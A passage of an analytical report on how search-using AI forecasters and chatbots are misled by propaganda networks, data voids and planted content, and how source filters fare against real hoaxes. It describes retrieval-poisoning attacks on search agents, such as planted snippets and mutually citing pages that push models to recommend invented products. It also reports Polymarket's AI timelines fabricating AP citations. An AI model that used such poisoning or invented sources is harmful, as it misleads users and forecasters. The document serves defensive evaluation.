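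Alyukov and colleagues also criticise an earlier NewsGuard report, which found that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 33% of answers. They say the report relied on obscure prompts and that the 33% included some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own study is small, and its chatbots date from spring 2025.

Their result fits a mixed explanation at least as well. A flood of articles would first have an effect on topics where no other articles compete with it, so citations confined to obscure topics don't show that the flooding failed. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research in which hostile states appear to target data voids on purpose. An attacker can also create a void and fill it with a single article by inventing an event, since no honest outlet will have covered something that never happened.

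In FDD's audit, chatbots cited the Pravda network or the Russian agency TASS for 20% of neutral questions on Ukraine, including one about casualty figures, which newspapers everywhere have covered. FDD offers another explanation for such citations, that the leading Western papers charge for access or block AI crawlers while state media are free. A topic that is well covered for human readers can therefore be close to a data void for a search tool.

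The cause matters to a forecaster mainly because it determines the remedy. A deployer can exclude a known set of problem sites, but if the problem is missing coverage, excluding those sites leaves the question with no evidence or with whatever the search ranks next.

### What an exclusion list changed

GDI tried the first remedy on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. GDI reported this result even though it favours such lists.

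The probable reason is that other sites also carried the story. An aggregator or local site that quotes the Russian defence ministry isn't on the list, so the model can take the claim from there. The foundation's material in the Demos audit reached the models through so many links that anyone maintaining a list would have to track the story from site to site. Excluding domains works best against material that other sites don't repeat.

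Excluding state-aligned outlets also removes some useful reporting. Governments announce their own decisions through the media they control, and forecasting questions are often about those decisions. A deployer who excluded every outlet on FDD's list would lose Anadolu, which might well be the first to report a genuine announcement of a Turkish cabinet reshuffle. The agency's lack of independence from the government is hardly a drawback on a question about the reshuffle, though it would be a serious one on a question about the size of a protest.

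Automating the list is risky. When FDD's researchers asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets among the sources they had collected, it missed Iran's state-owned Press TV and added Cuba's state news agency, Prensa Latina, which wasn't in the collection.

### Pages that anyone can write on

Some large, familiar domains publish whatever their users post, so an allowlist that includes them lets in text from anyone. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how much search agents depend on such pages. They ran 176 questions through three open systems that search repeatedly and then write a report with sources. Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia and four similar platforms supplied 17% to 23% of the pages these systems retrieved.

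The same pages kept coming back for differently worded questions, and one video turned up for 11 of them. An attacker therefore only needs to post a comment on a page the agent already finds, rather than guess the agent's queries or get a new site into the index. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding about 13 words in praise of an invented product or business to the search snippet of a single page. The agents retrieved the altered snippet in 57% to 76% of runs, and when they did, 38% to 51% of their reports named the invented product or business. Cryptocurrency questions were harder to influence, at 0% to 30%.

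These questions were mostly about topics such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelled subscriptions, which people discuss at length on forums. Products also differ widely in how much they rely on such pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. Similarly, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that only 18 of 4,932 citations by two general-purpose OpenAI models went to Reddit. A deployer would have to check its own forecaster's search records to know how exposed it is.

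Blocking the eight platforms in one of the open systems reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The system didn't run extra searches to replace the lost pages. A grading model scored the reports at 4.26 out of 5 with the block and 4.30 without it, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes. The average page count also gives little information about questions that had only two pages before the block.

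Models don't always follow the pages they retrieve, and they differ widely in how readily they do. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 requests for advice about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They altered one of the top ten search results, or replaced the first three, to promote an attacker's product or service. The share of attacks that led the model to recommend it ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

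| Attack | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden text or a misleading snippet | Under 3% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree | 25% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37% |

Success rose with the number of distinct sources, but repeating the same source made no difference. Zhang and Stadie's forecasters had shown a similar pattern, in which different framings reached the model far more often than paraphrases did.

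The scores of the most resistant models may not carry over to forecasting. A request for a product recommendation has well-known genuine answers, so a model can choose a familiar brand. A forecaster that reads about an invented event usually has no competing account to choose. Resistance can also come from distrust of unfamiliar names, and on an obscure forecasting question nearly all the names are unfamiliar. In a separate test without any attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate piece of software, in 8 of 10 cases, much as the judges in Zhang and Stadie's experiments flagged genuine news.

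Attacks that fail by this measure can still influence an answer. When the three pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product still shifted noticeably towards it. A chatbot user might not notice such a shift, but it would change an AI forecaster's probability.

### What a source list costs when few outlets report

An allowlist is the obvious response to these problems, and it did not appear to reduce accuracy in Lu and Zhang's test. But the test has the weaknesses described in the experiments section, and it also provides little evidence about niche questions because of how its list, questions and archive were created.

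Lu and Zhang chose publishers by output, so their list kept the outlets that supply most of the archive. Two-thirds of their 500 questions came from Polymarket, which offers questions it expects people to bet on, and those tend to be about events that many large outlets follow. Lu and Zhang also kept only questions whose outcome plausibly depends on the news. The archive held only English articles of at least 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words. Spanish-language regional papers and two-sentence official notices were therefore missing before the filter ran, so it could not remove them.

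The average score would barely show the damage anyway. If the list had removed all the evidence on 25 of the 500 questions and worsened the Brier score on each by 0.1, the overall average would have risen by only 0.005.

Other research suggests that niche outlets are at a disadvantage even without a list. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots tend to cite pages from more popular domains than their search results contain overall. It measured popularity with the Tranco domain ranking and treated it as a sign of authority. Popular domains may also be authoritative on a national election, but for a question about a mining permit, the most popular domain in the results could be an international site with one sentence on the subject. The regional paper that sent a reporter would rank far below it.

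An outlet on an allowlist may still contribute nothing. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. If that share held for an allowlist of 100 major newspapers, a forecaster could read only about 29 of them. A deployer should therefore count the articles that each listed outlet returns.

A source list limited to one language can also exclude the only good source. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, told NPR that he had seen conspiracy theories whose only rebuttal was in Turkish, and that a chatbot had found and summarised it for him. An English-only list would have removed the rebuttal and probably kept the theory. But searching in more languages also brings in more propaganda. In one NewsGuard test, chatbots cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in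 Mandarin answers but never cited Sputnik in English ones.

Chatbots may repeat a false story even when a local source debunking it is available. CivilNet, an Armenian news site, had reported that the videos behind the celebrity story were fake months before Hovhannisyan and colleagues, who work there, tested the chatbots. When asked whether famous artists had criticised the prime minister, the chatbots still answered "yes" in 11 of 24 responses.

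None of these figures measures coverage question by question. A deployer can measure it by running the search on its own questions with and without the list, then counting how many questions end up with at most one relevant article. Halawi and colleagues found that 16% of forecasts had fewer than five relevant articles before any source filter, which suggests that the number could be substantial.

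### One question under three filters

Suppose a forecaster receives this question on 10 November: will the provincial mining agency suspend a certain copper mine's permit before 1 December? Such suspensions are rare, so it starts at 5%. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) The search returns three documents:

1. A two-sentence notice on the agency's website gives the company until 25 November to repair a waste dam or lose its permit.
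2. A regional newspaper reports the notice and adds that its reporter visited the mine and saw no repair work.
3. A news site that first appeared in September reports that the agency's director has already signed the suspension order. This article is a fabrication.

The notice has a likelihood ratio of 6. The newspaper article adds a ratio of 2 for the visit alone, since the rest of it comes from the notice. The two genuine documents raise the odds from 1:19 to 12:19, a probability of 39%. The fabricated article would have a ratio of 20 if the forecaster believed it.

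Assume that the deployer applies the rating weight as an exponent between 0 and 1 on each ratio, which shrinks the influence of low-rated sources. Official sites get 0.9, and unrated sources, which include both the newspaper and the new site, get 0.35. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used these values for ranking.

| Filter | What remains | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three documents | 93% |
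| Allowlist of large publishers | Nothing | 5% |
| The same allowlist plus the agency's domain | The notice | 24% |
| Exclusion list of known bad sites | All three documents | 93% |
| Rating weight | All three, at reduced strength | 49% |
| Only the fabrication removed | The notice and the newspaper | 39% |

The allowlist stops the attack but also removes the deadline, the most important fact about the question. A reader could mistake the 5% for a confident forecast from a system that searched and found nothing worrying. Adding the agency's domain to the list recovers much of the loss at very little risk, since an attacker would have to break into the agency's website to exploit it.

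The exclusion list has no effect, because the fabricated story's site is too new for anyone to have listed it. The list could even do harm if it covered state media and the provincial government owned the newspaper. The filter would then drop the newspaper's account of the reporter's visit and keep the fabrication, giving a forecast of 86%.

The rating weight comes closest of the three, but partly by luck. It gives the newspaper and the new site the same weight, so it reduces the effect of true and false reports alike. On a day with no attack, the same weights would give 25% instead of 39%.

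The forecaster should first record why it has so little evidence. A filter that removed every result calls for a different response from a search that found none, and neither means that nothing has happened. The forecaster should then look for the origin of each claim. A signed suspension order should be on the agency's website, where the notice was. If the agency normally posts its orders the same day and this one isn't there, the forecaster can disregard the third article. The newspaper is easier to accept because the notice confirms the checkable part of its story, and web archive captures would show that the paper existed well before the question did.

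With those checks done, the forecast is 39%. If the agency posts its orders weeks late, the forecaster can't settle the matter and could instead cap the combined influence of the two unverified sites at a factor of 4, as in the compromise described earlier. The forecast would then lie between 24%, from the notice alone, and 56%. The forecaster should give the user that range and name the document that would narrow it. A program that trades on its own forecasts can't easily telephone the agency, as a person could, and would do better not to trade on this question until the order or the deadline arrives.

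## Case reports of false stories that reached trusted channels

In the invented mining case, a forecaster could check the false claim by looking for one document at its source. Similar checks would have exposed several real hoaxes that fooled journalists, traders and a mayor's staff. In two of them, the false text appeared on the genuine website of a press-release service or a government agency, so an allowlist would probably have admitted it.

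### Real channels, false senders

On 13 September 2021, the paid press-release wire GlobeNewswire carried a release headed "Walmart Announces Major Partnership With Litecoin (LTC)", which falsely claimed that Walmart's customers could soon pay with Litecoin, a cryptocurrency. *Fake News Alert* (Stafford, 2021) names Reuters, Bloomberg and CNBC among the outlets that repeated the story. Litecoin's official Twitter account also repeated it.

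GlobeNewswire distributed a fake press release announcing a partnership between Walmart and Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by nearly a third and fell back in less than an hour, according to Travers (2021), in *Walmart-Litecoin partnership news release pure bull*. Fox Business' *Litecoin tumbles on fake Walmart press release* (2021) puts the peak at $233.44. The security company Bitdefender recounts that the story was discredited after CNBC asked Walmart's press office about it. Walmart (2021) stated that it had no relationship with Litecoin, and GlobeNewswire withdrew the release. GlobeNewswire blamed a "fraudulent user account" and said that this had never happened before, according to Fox Business' *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'*.

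A domain check would have passed the release, because it was on GlobeNewswire's real site, even though the sender was impersonating Walmart. Digital Money Box's *Walmart and Litecoin Payment News Debunked by Walmart Spokesperson* (2021) lists the signs that it was fake: the wire account in Walmart's name had never published before, Walmart's own newsroom had no such announcement, and somebody had registered walmart-corp.com the previous month. Morris (2021), in *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn’t plan to start accepting Litecoin*, adds that the release referred to a website that didn't work.

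A forecaster could treat every press release as a claim by whoever opened the wire account, and look for the same announcement on the company's own domain. This would lose some genuine releases from firms that update their sites late. Taking the wire off the allowlist would not have kept the story out, because the forecaster could still have read it on Reuters or CNBC. A rule requiring three reputable outlets would also have accepted it, unless the program traced all three reports to the same release.

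Waiting an hour would also have worked, though not for a program that trades within minutes.

The Avon hoax used an official channel, EDGAR, which is the public database of company filings run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Courthouse News reports that on 14 May 2015 a firm called PTG Capital Partners gained access to EDGAR and filed an offer to buy all the shares of Avon, the cosmetics company, for $18.75 each. According to the finance publication CFO, the offer was 181% above the market price, and Avon's shares rose 20% during the day.

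The offer was false. The SEC accused Nedko Nedev, who it said owned Avon securities, of submitting the false filing. Within three weeks, a court froze two brokerage accounts containing about $2 million. Prosecutors later brought criminal charges over the same conduct. In the civil case, the SEC dropped PTG as a fictitious entity before the court entered a default judgment against Nedev in 2020.

The SEC's complaint also described two earlier false bids. A 2012 bid for Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory offered a 27% premium and raised the share price by 4.6%. A 2014 bid for the insurer Tower Group raised its share price by 32%.

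Traders seem to have doubted the Avon filing. If they had been certain of the offer, the shares should have risen by nearly 181%, so the 20% rise suggests they gave it about an 11% chance (20 / 181), assuming nothing else moved the price. The same calculation for Rocky Mountain gives 17%. Even that much belief was enough for somebody who already held the shares to profit.

The SEC hosts filings without vouching for them, so a rule that accepts an institution's announcements about its own decisions should not cover everything on its website. PTG had no history on EDGAR before that day, which was a warning sign, but honest bidders sometimes set up a new company for a takeover. A forecaster would do better to look for confirmation from Avon than to reject every new filer.

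These incidents involved two lookalike domains, walmart-corp.com and poiymarket.com. The second resembles Polymarket's address when the "i" is capitalised. Sims's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found this address in promotional videos of invented bets. An exact comparison of domains would reject both addresses. Neither imitated a news site, and none of the incidents involved an expired news domain that somebody had bought for its history.

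### A pollster with no polls

In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls of three American elections. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old graduate, had invented the figures and built the firm's website with AI, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*, which cites his interview with the *Guardian*. One poll put the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, nearly 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. The three-page poll had one sentence on methodology, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*.

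The *California Post* and several local television and radio stations reported the fake poll as real, and Bass's campaign promoted it on X. According to CalMatters' *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026), her spokesman said the campaign thought the poll was legitimate because several news outlets had reported it. Those reports all came from the same three pages, so the campaign was wrong to treat them as independent confirmation.

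The poll stood for several days until Median withdrew it on 17 August, after a *Los Angeles Times* reporter began asking questions. Median called the project a "short-term social experiment". The *Guardian* then traced Prakash through domain-registration data and other web records.

Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, report that none of the three polls entered the election poll databases of the *New York Times*, Real Clear Politics or FiftyPlusOne. The *Times* and FiftyPlusOne noticed that basic information was missing, such as who ran the firm. They asked Median, got no reply and left the polls out.

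Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, conceded that the firm could have come up with plausible answers. A language model could help an attacker write them. The rule also has a drawback, because many genuine pollsters publish little about their methods, and a primary election may have few good polls.

Median's site was about a week old, so a check on site age would have flagged Median's own pages, but not the same figures in the *California Post*. The forecaster has to apply the check to the organisation that produced the poll as well as to the outlet that reported it.

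### What moved on the prediction markets

Many people suspected a "pump and dump", in which someone buys contracts on a candidate, spreads good news about her and sells once the price rises. After the campaign's post, the price of a contract on Bass winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents on Kalshi, an American prediction market. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after the post. A typical trade in the week before was worth less than $10.

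Nobody has shown that Prakash profited. He denies betting, and Kalshi found no bets by him on these races, according to Michigan Public's copy of the NPR story *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*. That copy says he did not appear to have a Polymarket account, while KERA News' version (2026) says only that he did not appear to have one on Polymarket's US app. The company was still checking its larger overseas platform, where people trade anonymously.

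Kalshi's spokesman argued that the small price change showed that election markets are "a filter for misinformation", because traders lose money if they act on bad information. The company also cited its own study of an earlier market, in which a trader spent more than a million dollars on one candidate and moved the odds for only nine seconds. The price moved only two cents here, but the fake was crude, with one sentence of methodology, and a more convincing one might move the price further.

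A rumour had much more effect on Polymarket in November 2025. Readers misread a screenshot from Arkham Intelligence, a site that tracks cryptocurrency transfers, as showing that the company Strategy had sold some of its bitcoin. Protos' *Traders earned 10x on fake news that Strategy sold bitcoin* reports that the price of a bet on a sale rose from 3% to as much as 45%, then fell to 4% after Strategy's Michael Saylor denied selling. The transfers were real but were not sales, so checking the screenshot's source would not have exposed the mistake. Only about $1 million had been traded in the market, which probably made the price easier to move.

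Median's other two polls had no visible effect on prices. The Wisconsin poll gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley in the Democratic primary for governor, but Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Other polls had also put him far behind, so the fake poll added little to what traders already believed. Even a perfect filter would have left a forecaster just as wrong about the winner.

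Prediction markets may also encourage false stories by showing content farms which subjects people are betting on. *Manufactured Odds* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that monitors online risks for businesses, makes this argument. It counted about 1,500 posts falsely claiming that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy. The posts peaked in late March 2026, when Polymarket's odds of a bankruptcy also jumped. But Beyond Meat published its quarterly results at that time, which could explain both increases, and Alethea does not claim a causal link.

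Denials can be unreliable. Alethea also found about 1,600 posts from November 2025 to April 2026 claiming that Tim Cook was stepping down as Apple's chief executive. Cook rejected the retirement rumours in a television interview in March, but on 20 April Apple announced that he would step down in September. Asking the company would have exposed the Walmart story, but a forecaster that dropped every claim its subject denied would have dropped this correct one.

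### Invented newsrooms and reporters

On 25 June 2026, a website called The Editorial reported that a media company had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced their reporters with AI and closed the papers. The story was false and probably machine-written. Many people shared it, including a blogger whose post, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, now opens with a correction. The Editorial removed the article a few days later, and by 9 July the site had disappeared, according to BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026).

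A forecaster could have discovered that the story was false by looking up the newspapers it named. One of them, the *Shelby County Reporter*, was still publishing and won a state award two days after the article appeared. Tom Arenberg, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama and wrote the BirminghamWatch commentary, could not confirm the biographies of The Editorial's reporters.

The site's purpose is unknown. In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, the same blogger suggests that it was meant to feed propaganda to language models. Most of its articles were about subjects such as Taiwan and took a China-friendly line. Its stories about journalism might have attracted links from trusted sites, which would have made the other articles look reliable. The blogger offers no direct evidence and admits that the theory may be wrong. If it is right, a filter that judged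 sites by which other sites link to them would have helped the attacker.

Invented names can reveal machine-written text. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes research from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on names that language models produce repeatedly when asked for experts. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" appear in hundreds of separately produced documents as volcano experts, astronauts and academic authors. A filter could check bylines and quoted experts against a list of such names, but it would also flag real people called Marcus Chen, and an attacker can easily use other names.

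A fake news site can build a good factual record by copying genuine articles, which makes it harder to spot. The *South Florida Standard* presented itself as a local news site, but all its writers were fake and it plagiarised much of its content from other outlets. Futurism's *Sloperation Down* reports that the site closed after journalists exposed it. Duplicate detection could match copied articles to the outlets that published them first.

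News outlets have also published work by invented writers. *Wired* ran an article by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance journalist who did not exist. Joshi's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* describes a pitch to Jacob Furedi, editor of the newsletter *Dispatch*, about a former Colorado mining town called Gravemont where people supposedly trained in death investigation. Furedi became suspicious when he looked for more details. The trade publication Press Gazette lists the *Mississippi Free Press* among AI failures for publishing a machine-written column by a fake author.

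A domain check, an outlet rating and a long publication history would all have counted in the *Wired* article's favour. An author check might also have failed to catch it, because each published article gives the invented author a longer record. Searching for the people and places in the story is more reliable, but it takes time and may lead to the rejection of a true report about a little-known town.

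### Citations to articles that do not exist

Polymarket shows AI-written news timelines beside some of its markets. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, collected these timelines from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that the more than 65,000 entries included 353 web addresses attributed to the Associated Press (AP) that AP confirmed were not its stories.

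One timeline entry falsely reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a 2028 presidential run, and its link led to a page that doesn't exist. Six weeks later, another entry cited AP for a fundraising shortfall that had supposedly cut her market price by 40%. The timelines used such invented events to explain real price movements.

The AI had apparently made up these articles, so the errors did not require an attacker. A program can catch such errors by opening each link and confirming that the page exists and supports the claim. For AP, it could also check the address, because genuine AP article addresses contain an item ID and these did not. A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by copying addresses directly from its search results instead of generating them with a language model.

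Other entries linked to real pages but credited them to the wrong outlet. On 23 May 2026, a timeline cited the *Financial Times* for a report that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The link led to Pravda Trump, a site in the Pravda network. The *Financial Times*' own article described the two countries as "edging closer" and reported that President Trump put the odds at 50/50. The timelines cited the network more than a thousand times, and dozens of those links carried the name of another outlet, such as Reuters. Comparing the outlet's name with the linked domain would have caught the false labels, and an exclusion list containing the network's domain would have blocked the pages.

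Polymarket's posts on X have contained errors too. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* describes one, a misleading claim that deportations would cost Minnesota a seat in Congress. The Department of Homeland Security amplified the claim before Polymarket deleted the post. The claim seems to have come from a headline on a newsletter site, but a forecaster that trusted government accounts might have counted it as officially confirmed.

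The Pravda Trump entry is the closest of these incidents to the laboratory attacks on forecasters, because an AI feature in public use passed on a misleading article under a trusted name. But the timelines do not produce probabilities, and there is no evidence that the entry changed anyone's forecast. None of the reports on these incidents confirms that a planted article changed the forecasts of an AI forecaster in use. Such a case could easily stay hidden, because it would come to light only if the operator kept the retrieved articles, noticed the false one and told the public.

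### Matching the incidents to filters

Case reports can't show how often false stories reach trusted channels. People learn about a hoax only when someone exposes it, so the most successful ones may be missing from the record. Most failed attempts are missing too, because a press release that a wire rejects seldom makes the news. Without a count of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate for attackers or a catch rate for filters. GlobeNewswire's statement that nothing similar had happened before covers only the cases it knew about.

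The matches below are judgments made in hindsight. Nobody ran these filters at the time, and choosing the right check is much easier once a story is known to be false.

| Incident | False signal | Genuine signal | Filter that would have worked | Filter that would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart and Litecoin, 2021 | The sender | The wire's domain; reports in major outlets | Looking for the announcement on Walmart's site | Allowlist that includes the wire; counting outlets |
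| Avon, 2015 | The bidder | The SEC's database | Requiring confirmation from Avon | Domain check |
| Median Strategies, 2026 | The pollster and its figures | The outlets that repeated the poll | Requiring details of staff and methods; tracing reports to one origin | Allowlist of news outlets; counting outlets |
| Strategy's bitcoin, 2025 | The claim that transfers were sales | Arkham's transfer data | Checking what the transfers were | Verifying the screenshot's source |
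| The Editorial, 2026 | The reporters and the closures | The names of real newspapers | Looking up the newspapers | Exclusion list that did not yet include the site |
| "Margaux Blanchard" | The author | *Wired*'s domain and reputation | Checking the people and places in the story | Domain check; outlet rating |
| Polymarket's AP citations, 2026 | The cited articles | AP's reputation | Opening the links | Trusting the AP label |
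| Pravda Trump cited as the *Financial Times*, 2026 | The publisher's name | The link's actual domain | Comparing name and domain; exclusion list | Allowlist that reads only the name |
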